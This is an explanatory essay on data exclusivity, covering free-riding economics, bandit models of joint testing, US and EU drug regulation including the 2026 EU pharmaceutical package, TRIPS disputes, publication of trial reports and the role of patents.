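# Data exclusivity: property rights over costly test evidence, from medicines to AI safety

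## Why firms wait for others to run the test

Data exclusivity is a period in which a regulator may not let a rival rely on the first firm's test results to win approval. It applies to products that need a regulator's permission before they can be sold, above all medicines. Drug regulators ask for evidence that a medicine is effective, safe and of sound quality, and the trials that produce this evidence are expensive. The firm that pays for them and wins the first approval is the originator. A follower, a firm that enters later with the same or a similar product, can usually skip most of that expense. *Data Exclusivity in the European Union* (Boulet, Garrison and 't Hoen, 2019) describes how the maker of a generic drug shows that its copy is bioequivalent to the original (roughly, that it acts in the body in the same way) and for the rest points to the trials already on file with the agency.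 Using someone else's tests to win approval is called reliance, and data exclusivity suspends it for some years.

The United States introduced data exclusivity for medicines in 1984, and Europe followed in 1987. Its defenders argue that firms would run fewer trials if rivals could use the results immediately. Critics, including Boulet and colleagues, see it as a strong monopoly that regulators grant automatically. The same problem arises wherever evidence is expensive to produce and cheap to share, as with pesticides, exploratory oil wells, medical devices and, more recently, the safety tests that developers run on AI models.

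Steel that one factory uses is gone for the others, but a test result, such as a finding that a compound damages the liver, can serve fifty firms as well as one. Economists call something a public good when many people can use it at once and nobody can easily keep them from doing so. It is best to let everyone use a test result once it exists, but somebody has to pay for the test first, and a firm that expects everyone to use the result has little reason to pay for it.

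### Two firms and one test

Suppose a test costs 60 and its result is worth 40 to each of two firms. One test would leave the firms 20 better off in total, but neither runs it. If the other firm doesn't test, a firm avoids a loss of 20 by waiting. If the other firm does test, it saves 60 by waiting, because it gets the result free. Both firms therefore have reason to free ride, which means waiting for another firm to pay for a test and then using the result.

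Cheaper tests cause a milder version of the problem. If the test costs 30, either firm would gain 10 by running it alone, but 40 if the other firm ran it first. Each firm therefore has a reason to wait for a while, so the test probably still happens, but later than it should.

The cost is again 60, but now a regulator can choose among three rules. Under free reliance, the case just described, the follower uses the originator's result and pays nothing.

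Exclusivity bars the follower from relying on the originator's result. This makes the test worthwhile only if the follower's absence raises the result's value to the originator by at least 20, from 40 to the 60 that the test costs. The gain can come from sales that the follower would otherwise have made or from a higher price. Suppose the originator captures 30 of the follower's 40, and the other 10 is lost because the originator does not serve some customers, who go without. The result is then worth 70 to the originator, so it runs the test and comes out 10 ahead.

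A third possibility is data compensation, a rule that lets a follower rely on the originator's tests if it pays a share of their cost or value. If the follower pays 30, the originator nets 40 − 60 + 30 = 10, the follower nets 40 − 30 = 10, and both use the result.

| Rule | Originator, if it tests | Follower | Pair together | Does anyone test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free reliance | −20 | +40 | +20 | No |
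| Exclusivity, no sales gained | −20 | 0 | −20 | No |
| Exclusivity, 30 gained in sales | +10 | 0 | +10 | Yes |
| Follower pays 30 | +10 | +10 | +20 | Yes |

The payment's apparent advantage depends on its size. Below 20, the originator still loses money and does not test. Above 40, the follower stays away. A payment of 25 leaves the follower with 15 and the originator with 5, so each firm would still rather go second. The two roles are equally profitable only at 30. Someone has to find that figure without knowing what the result is worth to either firm, and both firms have reasons to misstate it. Exclusivity is easier for the regulator, who only has to count years. However, the table makes exclusivity look better than it is because it leaves out the buyers. A sole seller can often earn more than two competitors combined, and customers pay the difference.

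The two firms could sign a contract to split the cost of the test. That works if they know each other, but it is harder when the follower may be a company that does not exist yet.

All three rules have counterparts in law or in serious proposals. Boulet and colleagues describe regimes that forbid dishonest uses of test data but let the regulator use it to register a generic, regimes that permit reliance on the data in return for compensation, and regimes that grant exclusivity. A joint report by the World Health Organization, the World Intellectual Property Organization and the World Trade Organization, which the advocacy group KEI (Knowledge Ecology International) quotes, notes that the United States combines exclusivity with mandatory compensation for pesticides, but not for pharmaceuticals.

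### How long a group keeps testing

Most testing is a sequence of trials rather than the single purchase in the example. After each trial, the firm looks at the result and decides whether to go on. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, studied that decision with a two-armed bandit, a standard problem named after the slot machine, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two levers without knowing for certain which pays better. In their version, many players face the same problem at once, and each can learn from what the others try.

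This produces two opposing effects. One is the free-rider effect. The other, which they called the encouragement effect, leads a player to experiment more today because the findings may prompt others to experiment sooner, and the player can then learn from their findings.

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, built a simpler version that can be solved exactly. At every moment, each of N players (here, firms) divides one unit of effort between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option pays a known income, s. The risky option is either good for everybody or bad for everybody. A bad one never pays anything, while a good one pays out at random moments, λ times per unit of time on average, and its average income g is higher than s. Firms discount future income at the rate r. They all see each other's trials and results, so they share the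 same belief, p, which is the probability they give to the risky option being good.

When one firm has a success, p jumps to 1 and all the firms switch to the risky option. While firms test without success, p falls, and it falls faster when more of them are testing. Keller and colleagues had in mind health authorities that try a new drug beside an established one, and oil companies that can drill at an unexplored site or stay at an old one. In both cases, the cost of testing is the safe income the tester gives up in the meantime.

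A firm that cared only about today's income would abandon the risky option once p fell to s/g. A firm that looks ahead goes on a little longer, because a success would keep paying for years. If N firms act jointly, to maximise their average income, the belief at which they should stop is

stopping belief = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs], where μ = r/λ.

Setting N = 1 gives the stopping belief of a lone firm. If r equals λ, so that μ = 1, and the good option pays twice as much as the safe one, so that g = 2s, the lone firm stops at a belief of s/(2s + s) = 1/3. Five firms acting jointly stop at s/(6s + s) = 1/7. They keep testing through far more failures because a success by any one of them would benefit all five.

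Suppose five firms see each other's results but each decides for itself whether to test. Keller and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one equilibrium in which all firms follow the same rule and that rule depends only on the current belief. In that equilibrium, testing stops at a belief of one third, the same point at which a lone firm would stop, however many firms take part. The five firms together therefore do no more testing than one would alone. This is because, near the point where the firms would stop if they decided jointly, one more experiment is worth just enough to the whole group to cover its cost, and any single firm would pay that full cost for a fifth of the benefit.

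The gap between one third and one seventh makes a large difference to how much testing gets done. If the firms start at even odds, p = 1/2, the model's formula for total testing implies that the joint group does about 2.6 times as much as the five separate firms before giving up. If the risky option is in fact good, the separate firms abandon it by mistake half the time, compared with one time in six for the joint group.

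The separate firms also test more slowly. With these numbers, they start to cut back on testing when their belief falls to about 0.48, long before a lone firm would. At a belief of 0.4, a lone firm still puts all its effort into testing, while each of the five puts in a little over 3 percent. Together, the five test at about a sixth of the lone firm's speed.

The encouragement effect is missing from this model because a firm can draw the others into more testing only by having a success, and after a success it has nothing left to learn from their tests. Keller and Rady (2010) changed the model so that one success no longer settles the question. The effect then returns, and at least one firm keeps testing past the point where it would have stopped alone. Real safety evidence is probably closer to that case, since one clean trial seldom settles a question.

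Other results are also less pessimistic. Keller and colleagues found equilibria in which firms take turns in shorter and shorter shifts, so that nobody is ever the last to test. The group then comes close to the joint stopping belief, though still too slowly. Hörner, Klein and Rady, in *Overcoming Freeriding in Bandit Games*, showed that fully efficient equilibria exist if payoffs include continuous random noise and firms may react to more than the current belief, for instance to who has shirked. Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, found that secrecy can also help. Players who kept their results private could sometimes reach the best outcome for the group, provided they began optimistic enough and successes were not too likely. When results were public, testing stopped at the lone player's threshold, even if the players could coordinate through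 a mediator.

So free riding depends partly on what firms can see and how they respond to one another. But the model may understate the problem, because its firms affect each other only through what they learn, and none loses sales when a neighbour adopts the good option. In most markets, a follower who reads the result also takes some of the originator's customers, which makes going first even less attractive.

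### Reading, relying and selling

"Protecting the data" can mean that rivals may not read the results, that they may not rely on them, or that they may not sell a competing product. People often confuse these protections, but a law can grant any one of them without the others.

A right to keep test results secret controls who can read them. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, treats secrecy separately from use. Article 39.3 requires member states to protect certain undisclosed test data against "unfair commercial use" and, in a separate sentence, against disclosure. The ban on disclosure does not apply when publication is necessary to protect the public or when other steps protect the data against unfair commercial use. Boulet and colleagues argue that the article does not require exclusivity, and note that the negotiators rejected wording that would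 have required it.

Keeping test data secret indefinitely can have the same effect as granting a very long exclusivity. Before 1984, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, treated trial data as a trade secret with no end date. According to the book chapter *Beyond Traditional IP*, few generics therefore won approval, even after the patents on the original drugs had expired. The 1984 law gave originators a fixed term of exclusivity and let generic makers rely on the data afterward. This was a large improvement for generic makers, even though the law created a new exclusive right.

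A regulator can also let people read test evidence without letting them rely on it, as the European Medicines Agency (EMA) does. Under the *European Medicines Agency policy on publication of clinical data* (2019), anyone who registers can read the clinical reports for the medicines it covers, except for passages EMA has redacted. The terms of use forbid readers to use the reports to support a marketing application, and a watermark on the pages repeats the ban on commercial use. EMA accepts no responsibility for whether users follow the terms. The originator's real protection in Europe is that EMA will not consider a follower's application that relies on the originator's trials while exclusivity lasts.

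Companies have fought this separation in court. PTC Therapeutics and two animal-health firms wanted EMA to keep toxicology reports and a clinical study report entirely confidential, but they lost in January 2020. *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020) explains that such reports are not automatically confidential and that a company must show how releasing particular passages would harm it. The companies also objected that disclosure during the exclusivity period would interfere with later decisions about generics. The judges replied that those decisions would be made in separate proceedings from the one that had already closed.

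Data exclusivity restricts only a follower's reliance on the first company's trial data. FDA's *Small Business Assistance* states that the exclusivity for new drugs gives no protection against a duplicate whose maker files a full application with its own data. Boulet and colleagues report that, in practice, generic companies do not repeat the trials. Doing so costs too much and raises the ethical problem of experimenting on patients when the answer is already known.

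A right over selling takes effect later, after a copy has won approval. The European Union grants one called market protection, a period in which generics and biosimilars (close copies of biological medicines) may not be sold even if the regulator has approved them. It applies to copies that rely on the originator's trials, but not to a product with a full set of its own. According to the EMA's glossary entry *Market protection*, the agency can accept and authorise generics during this time, so a follower can complete the approval process while it waits to sell. Medicines for rare diseases receive a stronger right, which can also block applications. For ten years, regulators may not accept an application for a similar medicine for the same condition, according to EUPATI's *Market exclusivity*.

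The EU's new pharmaceutical law grants the two kinds of right in sequence. The Council of the EU's *The pharma package* sets out eight years of data protection followed by one year of market protection, with extensions for some products. The law enters into force on 23 December 2026, and most of it will apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026).

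### How a patent differs

A patent covers an invention, such as a molecule or a way of using it, while data exclusivity covers the evidence about that molecule. People often mistake data exclusivity for a kind of patent because both keep rivals from selling. According to an FDA newsletter, a patent holder may "exclude others from making, using, offering for sale, or selling" the invention. An inventor can obtain a patent before any patient has taken the drug, when nobody knows whether it works.

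Patents and exclusivity also start at different times. According to FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on Patents and Exclusivity*, the patent office can grant a patent at any point in a drug's development, and the term is 20 years from the date of filing. Exclusivity starts when the FDA approves the drug. Slow testing therefore uses up part of the patent term without shortening the exclusivity. A drug may have both protections, only one, or neither.

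Enforcement differs too. A patent holder has to sue, and may lose. With exclusivity, the FDA itself must hold back competing applications for a set time (Congressional Research Service, 2015), so the originator doesn't have to sue or risk a judge striking down the right.

The difference matters most for old or unpatentable substances. Testing a compound that chemists have known for a century may cost as much as testing a new one, but there may be no invention left to patent. Exclusivity can reward that testing. This also worries Boulet and colleagues, who point out that a company can hold a strong monopoly over an unpatented medicine.

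### What the right costs

Once a test result exists, letting another firm use it costs nothing, so any right that stops the firm from using it causes a loss. The loss is most visible in prices. Without generic competitors, the originator can charge more, some patients or health systems cannot pay, and the product spreads more slowly. Data compensation reduces this loss, though a follower that has paid for the data will try to recover the money from its customers.

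Exclusivity also harms research. If the result is worth 70 to each of the two firms and the test still costs 60, either firm would run the test even without exclusivity. If the second firm may rely on the first firm's result, together they gain 140 − 60 = 80. Under exclusivity, the second firm still finds it worthwhile to repeat the test, so together they gain only 140 − 120 = 20, having spent another 60 to learn what the first firm already knew. If the result is worth less than 60 to the second firm, it drops the project, and any improvement it might have made is lost.

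Oil drilling shows the choice clearly because a dry well is a test result. In a 1987 survey, Rowland and Hann warned that companies will put off drilling until a neighbour has gone first if they can see the results of each other's wells, and that they will drill where someone else has already found nothing if they cannot. Hodgson (2024) cites this survey in *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, which measures how much drillers in British waters lost by waiting for each other.

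Secrecy causes this second kind of duplication. A rule against reliance can leave the results public, which lets other firms avoid dead ends. EMA says it publishes results partly so that developers can learn from each other's successes and failures. But public results also allow the free riding in the bandit models, where firms copy a conclusion without needing anyone's file. A company that reads of a rival's success can immediately start work on a related compound and run its own trials, and data exclusivity does not prevent this.

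## Data exclusivity for new medicines in the United States and Europe

The Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984, known as the Hatch-Waxman Act after its two sponsors, brought data exclusivity to the United States. The act opened a short route to approval for generic makers. To compensate originators, Congress closed that route for the first five years after a new drug's approval, as Diependaele, Cockbain and Sterckx explain in *Raising the Barriers to Access to Medicines in the Developing World* (2016).

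### What a generic maker has to show

An originator starts with a compound that no regulator has assessed. It tests the compound in animals, then in a few people, often healthy volunteers, to find tolerable doses. It then runs trials in patients, first to choose a dose and then, in larger trials, to compare the drug with a placebo or another treatment. The company sends the results to the FDA with a description of its manufacturing and a proposed label, and the FDA decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the proposed use.

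The generic maker files an abbreviated new drug application, naming the approved drug as its reference. The maker must show that its product has the same active ingredient, strength and form, is taken in the same way and carries essentially the same label, and that the factory can produce it to a consistent quality. The maker runs a bioequivalence study instead of having to show that the drug treats the disease. Typically, a few dozen volunteers take both products on separate occasions while researchers measure how much of the drug reaches the blood.

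Whether a generic passes usually depends on two measurements, the peak concentration and the total exposure over time. For each, researchers divide the generic's average by the original's and calculate a 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio. The whole interval normally has to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. A generic with a ratio of 0.95 and an interval from 0.89 to 1.01 passes. One with a ratio of 0.88 and an interval from 0.78 to 0.99 fails, even though 0.88 is within the limits, because the study has not ruled out that the generic delivers too little of the drug.

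The FDA then reasons that because the originator's trials showed a certain amount of the ingredient in the blood to be safe and effective, and the copy delivers that amount, the copy should be safe and effective too. This reasoning relies on the originator's trials even if nobody at the generic company has read the trial files. Stopping a generic therefore requires a rule that binds the regulator, since keeping the trial files secret would not be enough.

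For a drug with a new active ingredient, that rule forbids the FDA to accept an abbreviated application until five years after the original approval. The FDA can start its review only after the application is filed, so approval comes later still. The one exception is that a generic maker may file after four years if it claims that the originator's patents are invalid or that its copy does not infringe them. If the originator then sues promptly, the FDA generally cannot approve the copy until seven and a half years after the original approval, unless the courts settle the dispute sooner.

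Other products and other kinds of evidence have their own terms.

| What the originator brought | US term, from approval | What the FDA may not do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A drug with a new active ingredient | 5 years, or 4 if the follower challenges a patent | Accept an application that relies on the originator's trials |
| New clinical studies needed to approve a change to a known drug | 3 years | Approve a copy that includes the change |
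| A new biological medicine | 4 years, then 8 more | Accept a biosimilar's application for 4 years, or approve it for 12 |
| A drug for a rare disease | 7 years | Approve the same drug for the same disease |

The three-year term covers only the change that the new studies supported, such as a new use or dose, so generic makers may still copy the older version. The FDA can accept and review applications during the three years, so a copy can be ready on the day the term ends. Paediatric studies can add six months to these terms.

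In 2010, Congress gave twelve years of data exclusivity to biological medicines (biologics), which are large molecules that companies make in living cells. PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade group, argues that biologics are harder and more expensive to produce, and that some countries do not grant patents on them. The industry has since asked trading partners to adopt this longer term for biologics, and some economists have proposed it for ordinary drugs.

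### Fifteen years of one drug

Apixaban, a blood thinner that Bristol-Myers Squibb and Pfizer sell as Eliquis, shows how the terms work out in practice.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 December 2012 | The FDA approves apixaban, and five years of exclusivity begin |
| 28 December 2016 | Generic makers that challenge a patent may file |
| 2017 | About 25 companies notify Bristol-Myers Squibb that they have filed, and lawsuits follow |
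| 28 December 2017 | Data exclusivity ends |
| 23 December 2019 | The FDA approves the first two generics |
| September 2021 | An appeals court upholds the patents |
| 1 April 2028 | Earliest date on which generic makers expect to sell, under the rulings and settlements |

Data exclusivity kept generic applications out for the first four years. Patents kept generics off the market for most of the fifteen years, and two approved generics have been waiting since 2019 to go on sale. Without exclusivity, the patent dispute would have started earlier, but the originator would probably still have won, so American patients might have had to wait just as long. Exclusivity determines when generics enter the market if a drug's patents are weak, missing or close to expiry, which was not the case here.

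### What Europe changed in 2026

Europe introduced data exclusivity in 1987, with a minimum of six years. Rules adopted in 2004, which still apply, give originators a combined ten years of protection. A generic maker cannot rely on the originator's trials for the first eight years and cannot sell its product for another two. Originators get an eleventh year if they win approval for a valuable new use during the first eight.

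Regulation (EU) 2026/2648 and Directive (EU) 2026/2649 replace the earlier law. The European Parliament approved them on 25 November 2026 and the EU published them on 3 December, EPTRI reports. Bird & Bird's *The EU Pharma Package* recounts that the European Commission wanted to cut data exclusivity from eight years to six, so that generics would arrive sooner and health systems would spend less, while the Parliament settled on seven and a half. The member states wanted to keep eight years, and the final law does. However, it shortens originators' automatic market protection from two years to one.

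A company can earn the lost year back, and one more:

| Step | Combined protection |
|---|---|
| Data protection, automatic | 8 years |
| Market protection, automatic | 9 years |
| Unmet medical need, or comparative trials and related conditions | 10 years |
| New use with significant clinical benefit | 11 years |

To address an unmet medical need, a medicine must treat a life-threatening or severely debilitating disease. According to DG SANTE's *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), a presentation by the Commission's health department, it must also either be the first medicine authorised for the disease or bring a clinically relevant improvement over existing ones. EMA will write the detailed criteria. If they are vague, a company planning its trials cannot tell whether its medicine will qualify.

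The year of protection for comparative trials is the part of the reform that most directly rewards better evidence. A trial against a placebo shows that a drug has an effect, but doctors usually want to know whether it works better than what they already prescribe. Companies may avoid testing this because their drug may do worse and because the trial has to be larger. The number of patients needed rises with the inverse square of the difference the trial has to detect. If a new drug beats a placebo by ten percentage points and the older drug by five, the second comparison needs roughly four times as many patients.

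A comparative trial earns the year of protection only if the medicine contains a new active substance and the comparator is relevant and in line with EMA's scientific advice. The company must also either file in the EU no later than 90 days after filing elsewhere or have run efficacy trials in more than one member state. If it can justify that a comparative trial was not feasible, it may qualify by doing both. An earlier draft from the member states had required the comparative trial, the prompt filing and the trials in several member states together. The lawmakers evidently wanted the year to encourage better evidence, research jobs and early access for European patients. A company can earn it whether or not its drug beats the comparator, which is sensible if the aim is to get the comparison made.

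The strength of the incentive depends on the drug's sales. Suppose the company pays for the comparative trial two years before approval. The extra year starts nine years after approval, so the income arrives on average about eleven and a half years after the expense. At a discount rate of 8 percent a year, each euro of that income is worth about 41 cents when the company pays for the trial. If the extra year would add €100 million in income, the company can justify spending up to €41 million more on the trial, or about €25 million if the drug has a 60 percent chance of approval. If it would add €10 million, the company can justify only a tenth as much. The comparisons that doctors need most may involve drugs that sell little, for which the incentive is weak. The extra year is also worth nothing to a company whose patents outlast it.

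Antibiotics are the extreme case, since doctors try to hold a valuable new one in reserve. The reform therefore lets the developer of a priority antimicrobial receive a voucher for one more year of data protection, which it can use on another of its medicines or sell once to another company. With the voucher, combined protection can reach twelve years. According to HSF Kramer's *Overview and Legislative Timeline* (2026), a company may use the voucher only in the fifth or sixth year of data protection, and not on a medicine with EU sales above €490 million in any of its first four years. The scheme ends after five vouchers or fifteen years. The patients and health systems that buy the other medicine pay for the antibiotic through an extra year of high prices, even if they never need it.

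A company that develops a new use for a known substance can receive four years of data protection if the product never had any, or if it was first authorised at least 25 years ago. Previously, a medicine for rare diseases could receive a separate ten-year period of market exclusivity for each rare disease it treated. In future, it will receive a single period of nine years from its first authorisation, or eleven years if it is a breakthrough medicine. Each approval for a further rare disease will extend that period by one year, up to a maximum of two years.

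Two provisions reduce the harm that exclusivity can do to the spread of new medicines. A member state can ask a company to supply its medicine, and a company that fails to do so within three years can lose its market protection in that state. If a member state issues a compulsory licence, which lets another manufacturer produce a patented medicine in a crisis, data and market protection no longer apply to that manufacturer. Bird & Bird note that this suspension covers only that licensee, in that country, while the licence lasts.

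Industry called the finished package an "opportunity missed" (Barrie, 2026, *EU’s new pharma package an “opportunity missed” industry says*). Evidence on whether the package works will take years to arrive. The new rules start to apply in December 2028, and applications that companies file before then stay under the old ones. A medicine submitted just after that date might win approval in late 2029, so the first generics to benefit from the shorter automatic term would go on sale around 2038.

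### Does world trade law require exclusivity?

Article 39.3 of TRIPS requires countries to protect undisclosed test data against "unfair commercial use" if they demand the data before approving a medicine or farm chemical that contains a new chemical entity, and if the data took considerable effort to produce. The agreement does not define "unfair commercial use", and governments have argued about its meaning since the 1990s.

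The United States and the drug industry read it as a duty to grant exclusivity. They argue that a regulator that approves a copy because of the originator's trials has used those trials for a competitor's commercial benefit. The Office of the US Trade Representative has maintained that the originator is entitled to a period in which regulators may not rely on its data. The wording somewhat supports this reading, since the separate ban on disclosure implies that unfair use means something more than disclosure.

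Diependaele and colleagues reply by separating several things people call "use". A follower might submit the originator's files as its own, a regulator might consult those files while assessing the copy, or a regulator might simply note that it or a foreign regulator has already found the drug safe. They argue that only the follower's submission is clearly commercial use, because a regulator is not in business. They also point to the Paris Convention, an older treaty on which Article 39 builds. It defines unfair competition as conduct "contrary to honest practices", such as false allegations about a competitor, and contains nothing about exclusive rights.

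The narrower reading seems better. It fits the Paris Convention and the negotiators' rejection of a text that would have required exclusivity. The article would still have an effect under this reading, since a country would have to stop a follower from using files that it obtained dishonestly. But no ruling has settled the question. The United States brought a complaint against Argentina at the World Trade Organization in 1999, partly over test data. The two governments settled in 2002 but recorded that they still disagreed about the article.

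The United States has used trade agreements to secure data exclusivity, which TRIPS may not require. NAFTA, the 1994 agreement with Canada and Mexico, required a "reasonable period", normally at least five years. The 2004 agreement with Chile set a firm minimum of five years for medicines and ten for farm chemicals. The agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic also covered approvals that rely on another country's decision. In a country that grants such approvals, a generic maker may be unable to enter the market even if the originator has not launched its drug there. The United States later softened the terms for Peru, Panama and Colombia. The Trans-Pacific Partnership would have added an eight-year term for biologics, but the United States withdrew in 2017 and the other members suspended that provision.

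It is doubtful that poorer countries gained much in return. Diependaele and colleagues cite a study from Guatemala in which exclusivity kept generics off the market while the originals sold at substantially higher prices. Jordan adopted exclusivity after its agreement with the United States and saw no additional foreign investment in drug manufacturing or research. One country's experience cannot show what would have happened without exclusivity, but the result is unsurprising, because companies deciding whether to develop a drug look mainly at sales in rich countries. Exclusivity in Jordan adds very little to a drug's worldwide return, while Jordanian patients face the full price increase.

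### Who may read the trial reports

A regulator's files contain much more than medical journals do. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's records of 74 antidepressant trials with the published literature. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, compared with 51 percent by the FDA's count.

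Like the files on antidepressants, those on other medicines are often closed. In 2007 two Danish researchers, Peter Gøtzsche and Anders Jørgensen, asked EMA for the trial reports on two slimming drugs. EMA refused, citing the companies' commercial interests. The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies, and in 2010 EMA agreed to release the reports. It then began to release other reports on request.

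In 2013 AbbVie and InterMune obtained court orders that temporarily stopped EMA from releasing reports on their drugs. A higher judge set the orders aside that November, and AbbVie dropped its case the following year after agreeing on redactions with EMA. Boehringer Ingelheim, a competitor developing its own treatment for the same lung disease, had requested the reports on InterMune's drug.

EMA meanwhile adopted a policy of publishing reports without waiting for requests, and the first appeared in October 2016. They include the company's summaries, the full study reports and the statistical methods, but not the records of individual patients. EMA suspended most of this work in 2018, when Britain's departure from the EU forced the agency to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed it in stages from 2023.

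In the case that PTC Therapeutics lost in 2020, one of the Court's advocates general, who give independent opinions on pending cases, recommended that such reports be presumed confidential. This would have reversed the burden by requiring EMA or the person asking to justify each release. The judges did not follow the recommendation.

Exclusivity ought to make the publication of trial reports easier for originators to accept. If a generic maker cannot rely on a trial for eight years, publishing the report at approval should not bring generic competition any sooner. A parliament can therefore order publication without taking away the originator's return on the trial. Diependaele and colleagues argue that the industry has pushed for exclusivity abroad partly because publication is spreading. Once a report is public, its contents are no longer "undisclosed", and the protection of Article 39.3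 may lapse.

That fear is reasonable in countries that demand a complete file of evidence and grant no exclusivity, because a follower could submit the published reports there. EMA's terms of use forbid this, but it is up to the originator to enforce them abroad. The fear is overdone where a regulator approves generics as the FDA does, since the follower never needed to see the reports and gains little from their publication.

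Exclusivity doesn't stop a company like Boehringer Ingelheim from learning from a competitor's report which doses failed, which patients responded and which measurements satisfied the regulator. Such learning harms the originator, though it benefits medicine, and it probably explains much of the resistance in court. AbbVie, InterMune and PTC all went to court even though the jurisdiction gave them at least ten years of combined protection.

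Exclusivity reduces what companies lose by disclosing their test data, but it does not make them want to disclose it. In Europe, a complaint by researchers, a change of policy at EMA and a series of court judgments led to the publication of companies' reports. The United States has had exclusivity for longer, but the FDA publishes its own reviewers' assessments and generally not the companies' full reports. A legislature that wants both testing and publication has to require publication separately.

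### Do originators deserve the right?

The industry defends data exclusivity mainly as an incentive. It argues that a guaranteed period without copies lets a company recover its costs, and that some drugs would never go into trials without that prospect. Diependaele and colleagues note that half the patent term or more has often passed by the time a drug reaches the market.

In *The Benefits from Giving Makers of Conventional "Small Molecule" Drugs Longer Exclusivity over Clinical Trial Data*, Goldman and colleagues (2011) simulated the effects of raising the US term for ordinary drugs from five years to the twelve that biologics receive. Their model followed successive generations of older people up to 2060. In the model, a longer term raised the expected income from drugs whose patents would run out early. Companies then developed more drugs, at a rate taken from earlier research on how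 drug development responds to market size, and the new drugs improved people's health. The longer term led to 228 additional approvals between 2020 and 2060, or just under six a year. They concluded that Americans would be better off, although patients in the early years would pay higher prices before many of the new drugs arrived.

The whole result depends on the link between income and new drugs, which the simulation assumes but does not test. If companies respond half as strongly to income, about half of the extra drugs disappear while the higher prices remain. The model also assumes that the additional drugs would be about as useful as earlier ones, which Diependaele and colleagues doubt. They argue that exclusivity pays the same for a trivial variation as for a breakthrough, and that the variation is cheaper to develop and less likely to fail, so a longer term may draw money toward trivial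 variations.

Critics also question whether the industry needs the help. The best-known estimate of the cost of developing a drug, $2.6 billion, comes from a research centre at Tufts University that was set up with industry money, and some commentators put the true figure as low as a quarter of that. Between 1995 and 2010, by the industry's own figures, annual research costs rose by $34.2 billion and revenues by $200.4 billion. But high average profits show only that successful drugs earn a great deal, not whether a company would pay for a trial of one particular drug with three years of patent life left, which is the decision exclusivity is supposed to change.

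A second argument is that trial results belong to the company as much as its factory does, because it paid for them. Diependaele and colleagues answer that the law has traditionally let people own the form in which they express knowledge, as with copyright, but not the knowledge itself. Even if the data were property, that alone would not bar others from using them. Governments can override a patent in a health emergency, but most data exclusivity laws have no such exception, so a generic maker with a compulsory licence could still have its application blocked. Europe's new rule on compulsory licences resolves this problem within the EU.

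The third argument is that free riding by generic makers is unfair. Diependaele and colleagues respond that nearly everything people do builds on others' efforts, and that the originator already has the advantage of reaching the market first. They add that exclusivity only postpones the free riding. This last point fails because the delay is the originator's reward. They argue more convincingly that unfairness, if there is any, justifies data compensation rather than a ban.

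Another argument against exclusivity is that repeating the trials would be unethical. A company that wanted to sell a copy of the drug before exclusivity expired would have to give healthy volunteers a drug whose side effects are already known, and give some patients doses that earlier trials have shown to be wrong. An ethics committee ought to reject such trials, so exclusivity is in practice a monopoly.

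Some critics would avoid the problem by funding trials publicly. *The Case for Public Funding and Public Oversight of Clinical Trials* (Lewis, Reichman and So, 2007) argues that trial results are a public good and that governments should therefore pay for them. Everyone could then use the results at once. Companies would also no longer test their own products, and the unpublished antidepressant trials show why that conflict of interest matters. A public body could also make comparisons that no company wants to make. In the 1990s the US National Institutes of Health organised the ALLHAT trial, in which more than 33,000 people with high blood pressure took either a cheap old diuretic or one of two newer drugs. In 2002 the researchers reported that the newer drugs were no better at preventing heart attacks. The makers of the newer drugs had little to gain from that result, and the diuretic was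 too cheap for anyone to profit much from showing that it worked well.

Public funding makes it difficult to decide what to test. A company that spends its own money has reason to drop a compound when early results are poor. A public agency would have to judge thousands of candidates, often using information from the companies that want them tested, and those companies would no longer pay for the trials that failed. The choice is easier once a drug is widely used, because by then doctors know which comparisons they lack and taxpayers are often already buying the drug.

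## Drug patents as a substitute for rights over trial results

Apixaban's patents kept generics off the American market long after its data exclusivity ended, and the same is true of most successful drugs. A company recovers the cost of its trials while its patent blocks generics, even though the patent covers the molecule and not the trials.

### How a patent on a molecule pays for trials

A company usually files its first patent when it has a promising compound but no results in people. Durvasula and Ouellette (2026), in *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race*, found start dates for the trials of 364 American drugs. For all but six, the company had filed at least one patent before the trials began, on average 26 months earlier.

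Patent law encourages drug companies to file early. The US patent office does not require human trials, and a company that is ready to start them normally has enough evidence for a patent. Waiting is risky because an invention must be new on the day of filing, and even a published plan for a trial can mean that it no longer counts as new. In 2012 an American appeals court rejected a patent on using a certain drug to prevent strokes because an earlier publication had described a trial to test the idea, although nobody yet knew whether the drug worked. Companies must register most trials publicly within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, so they file for patents before they register.

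Once the FDA approves the drug, the patent stops competitors from selling copies, so the originator can charge far more than the drug costs to make. The difference pays for the drug's trials and for the trials of drugs that failed.

The patent also determines who runs the trials, because a rival has little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars testing a compound it is not allowed to sell. Data exclusivity starts only at approval, so it cannot prevent two companies from spending years testing the same unpatented compound. The slower one might gain little from its trials.

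### Two kinds of knowledge

*Does Pharma Need Patents?* (Syed, 2025) argues that this arrangement protects the wrong thing. Developing a new drug requires two separate pieces of knowledge: that a compound exists and might be useful, and that it is safe and effective in people. Companies produce them in different ways and at very different costs.

Finding a compound takes many cheap attempts, and only about one candidate in a thousand reaches human trials. Between one in ten and one in five of those win approval, but each trial costs far more than any earlier step. Trials make up around 70 percent of development costs in the studies the industry prefers. Syed concludes that the search for compounds should be open to many competing teams, since some duplication there is cheap, but that trials need coordination because running them twice is a serious waste.

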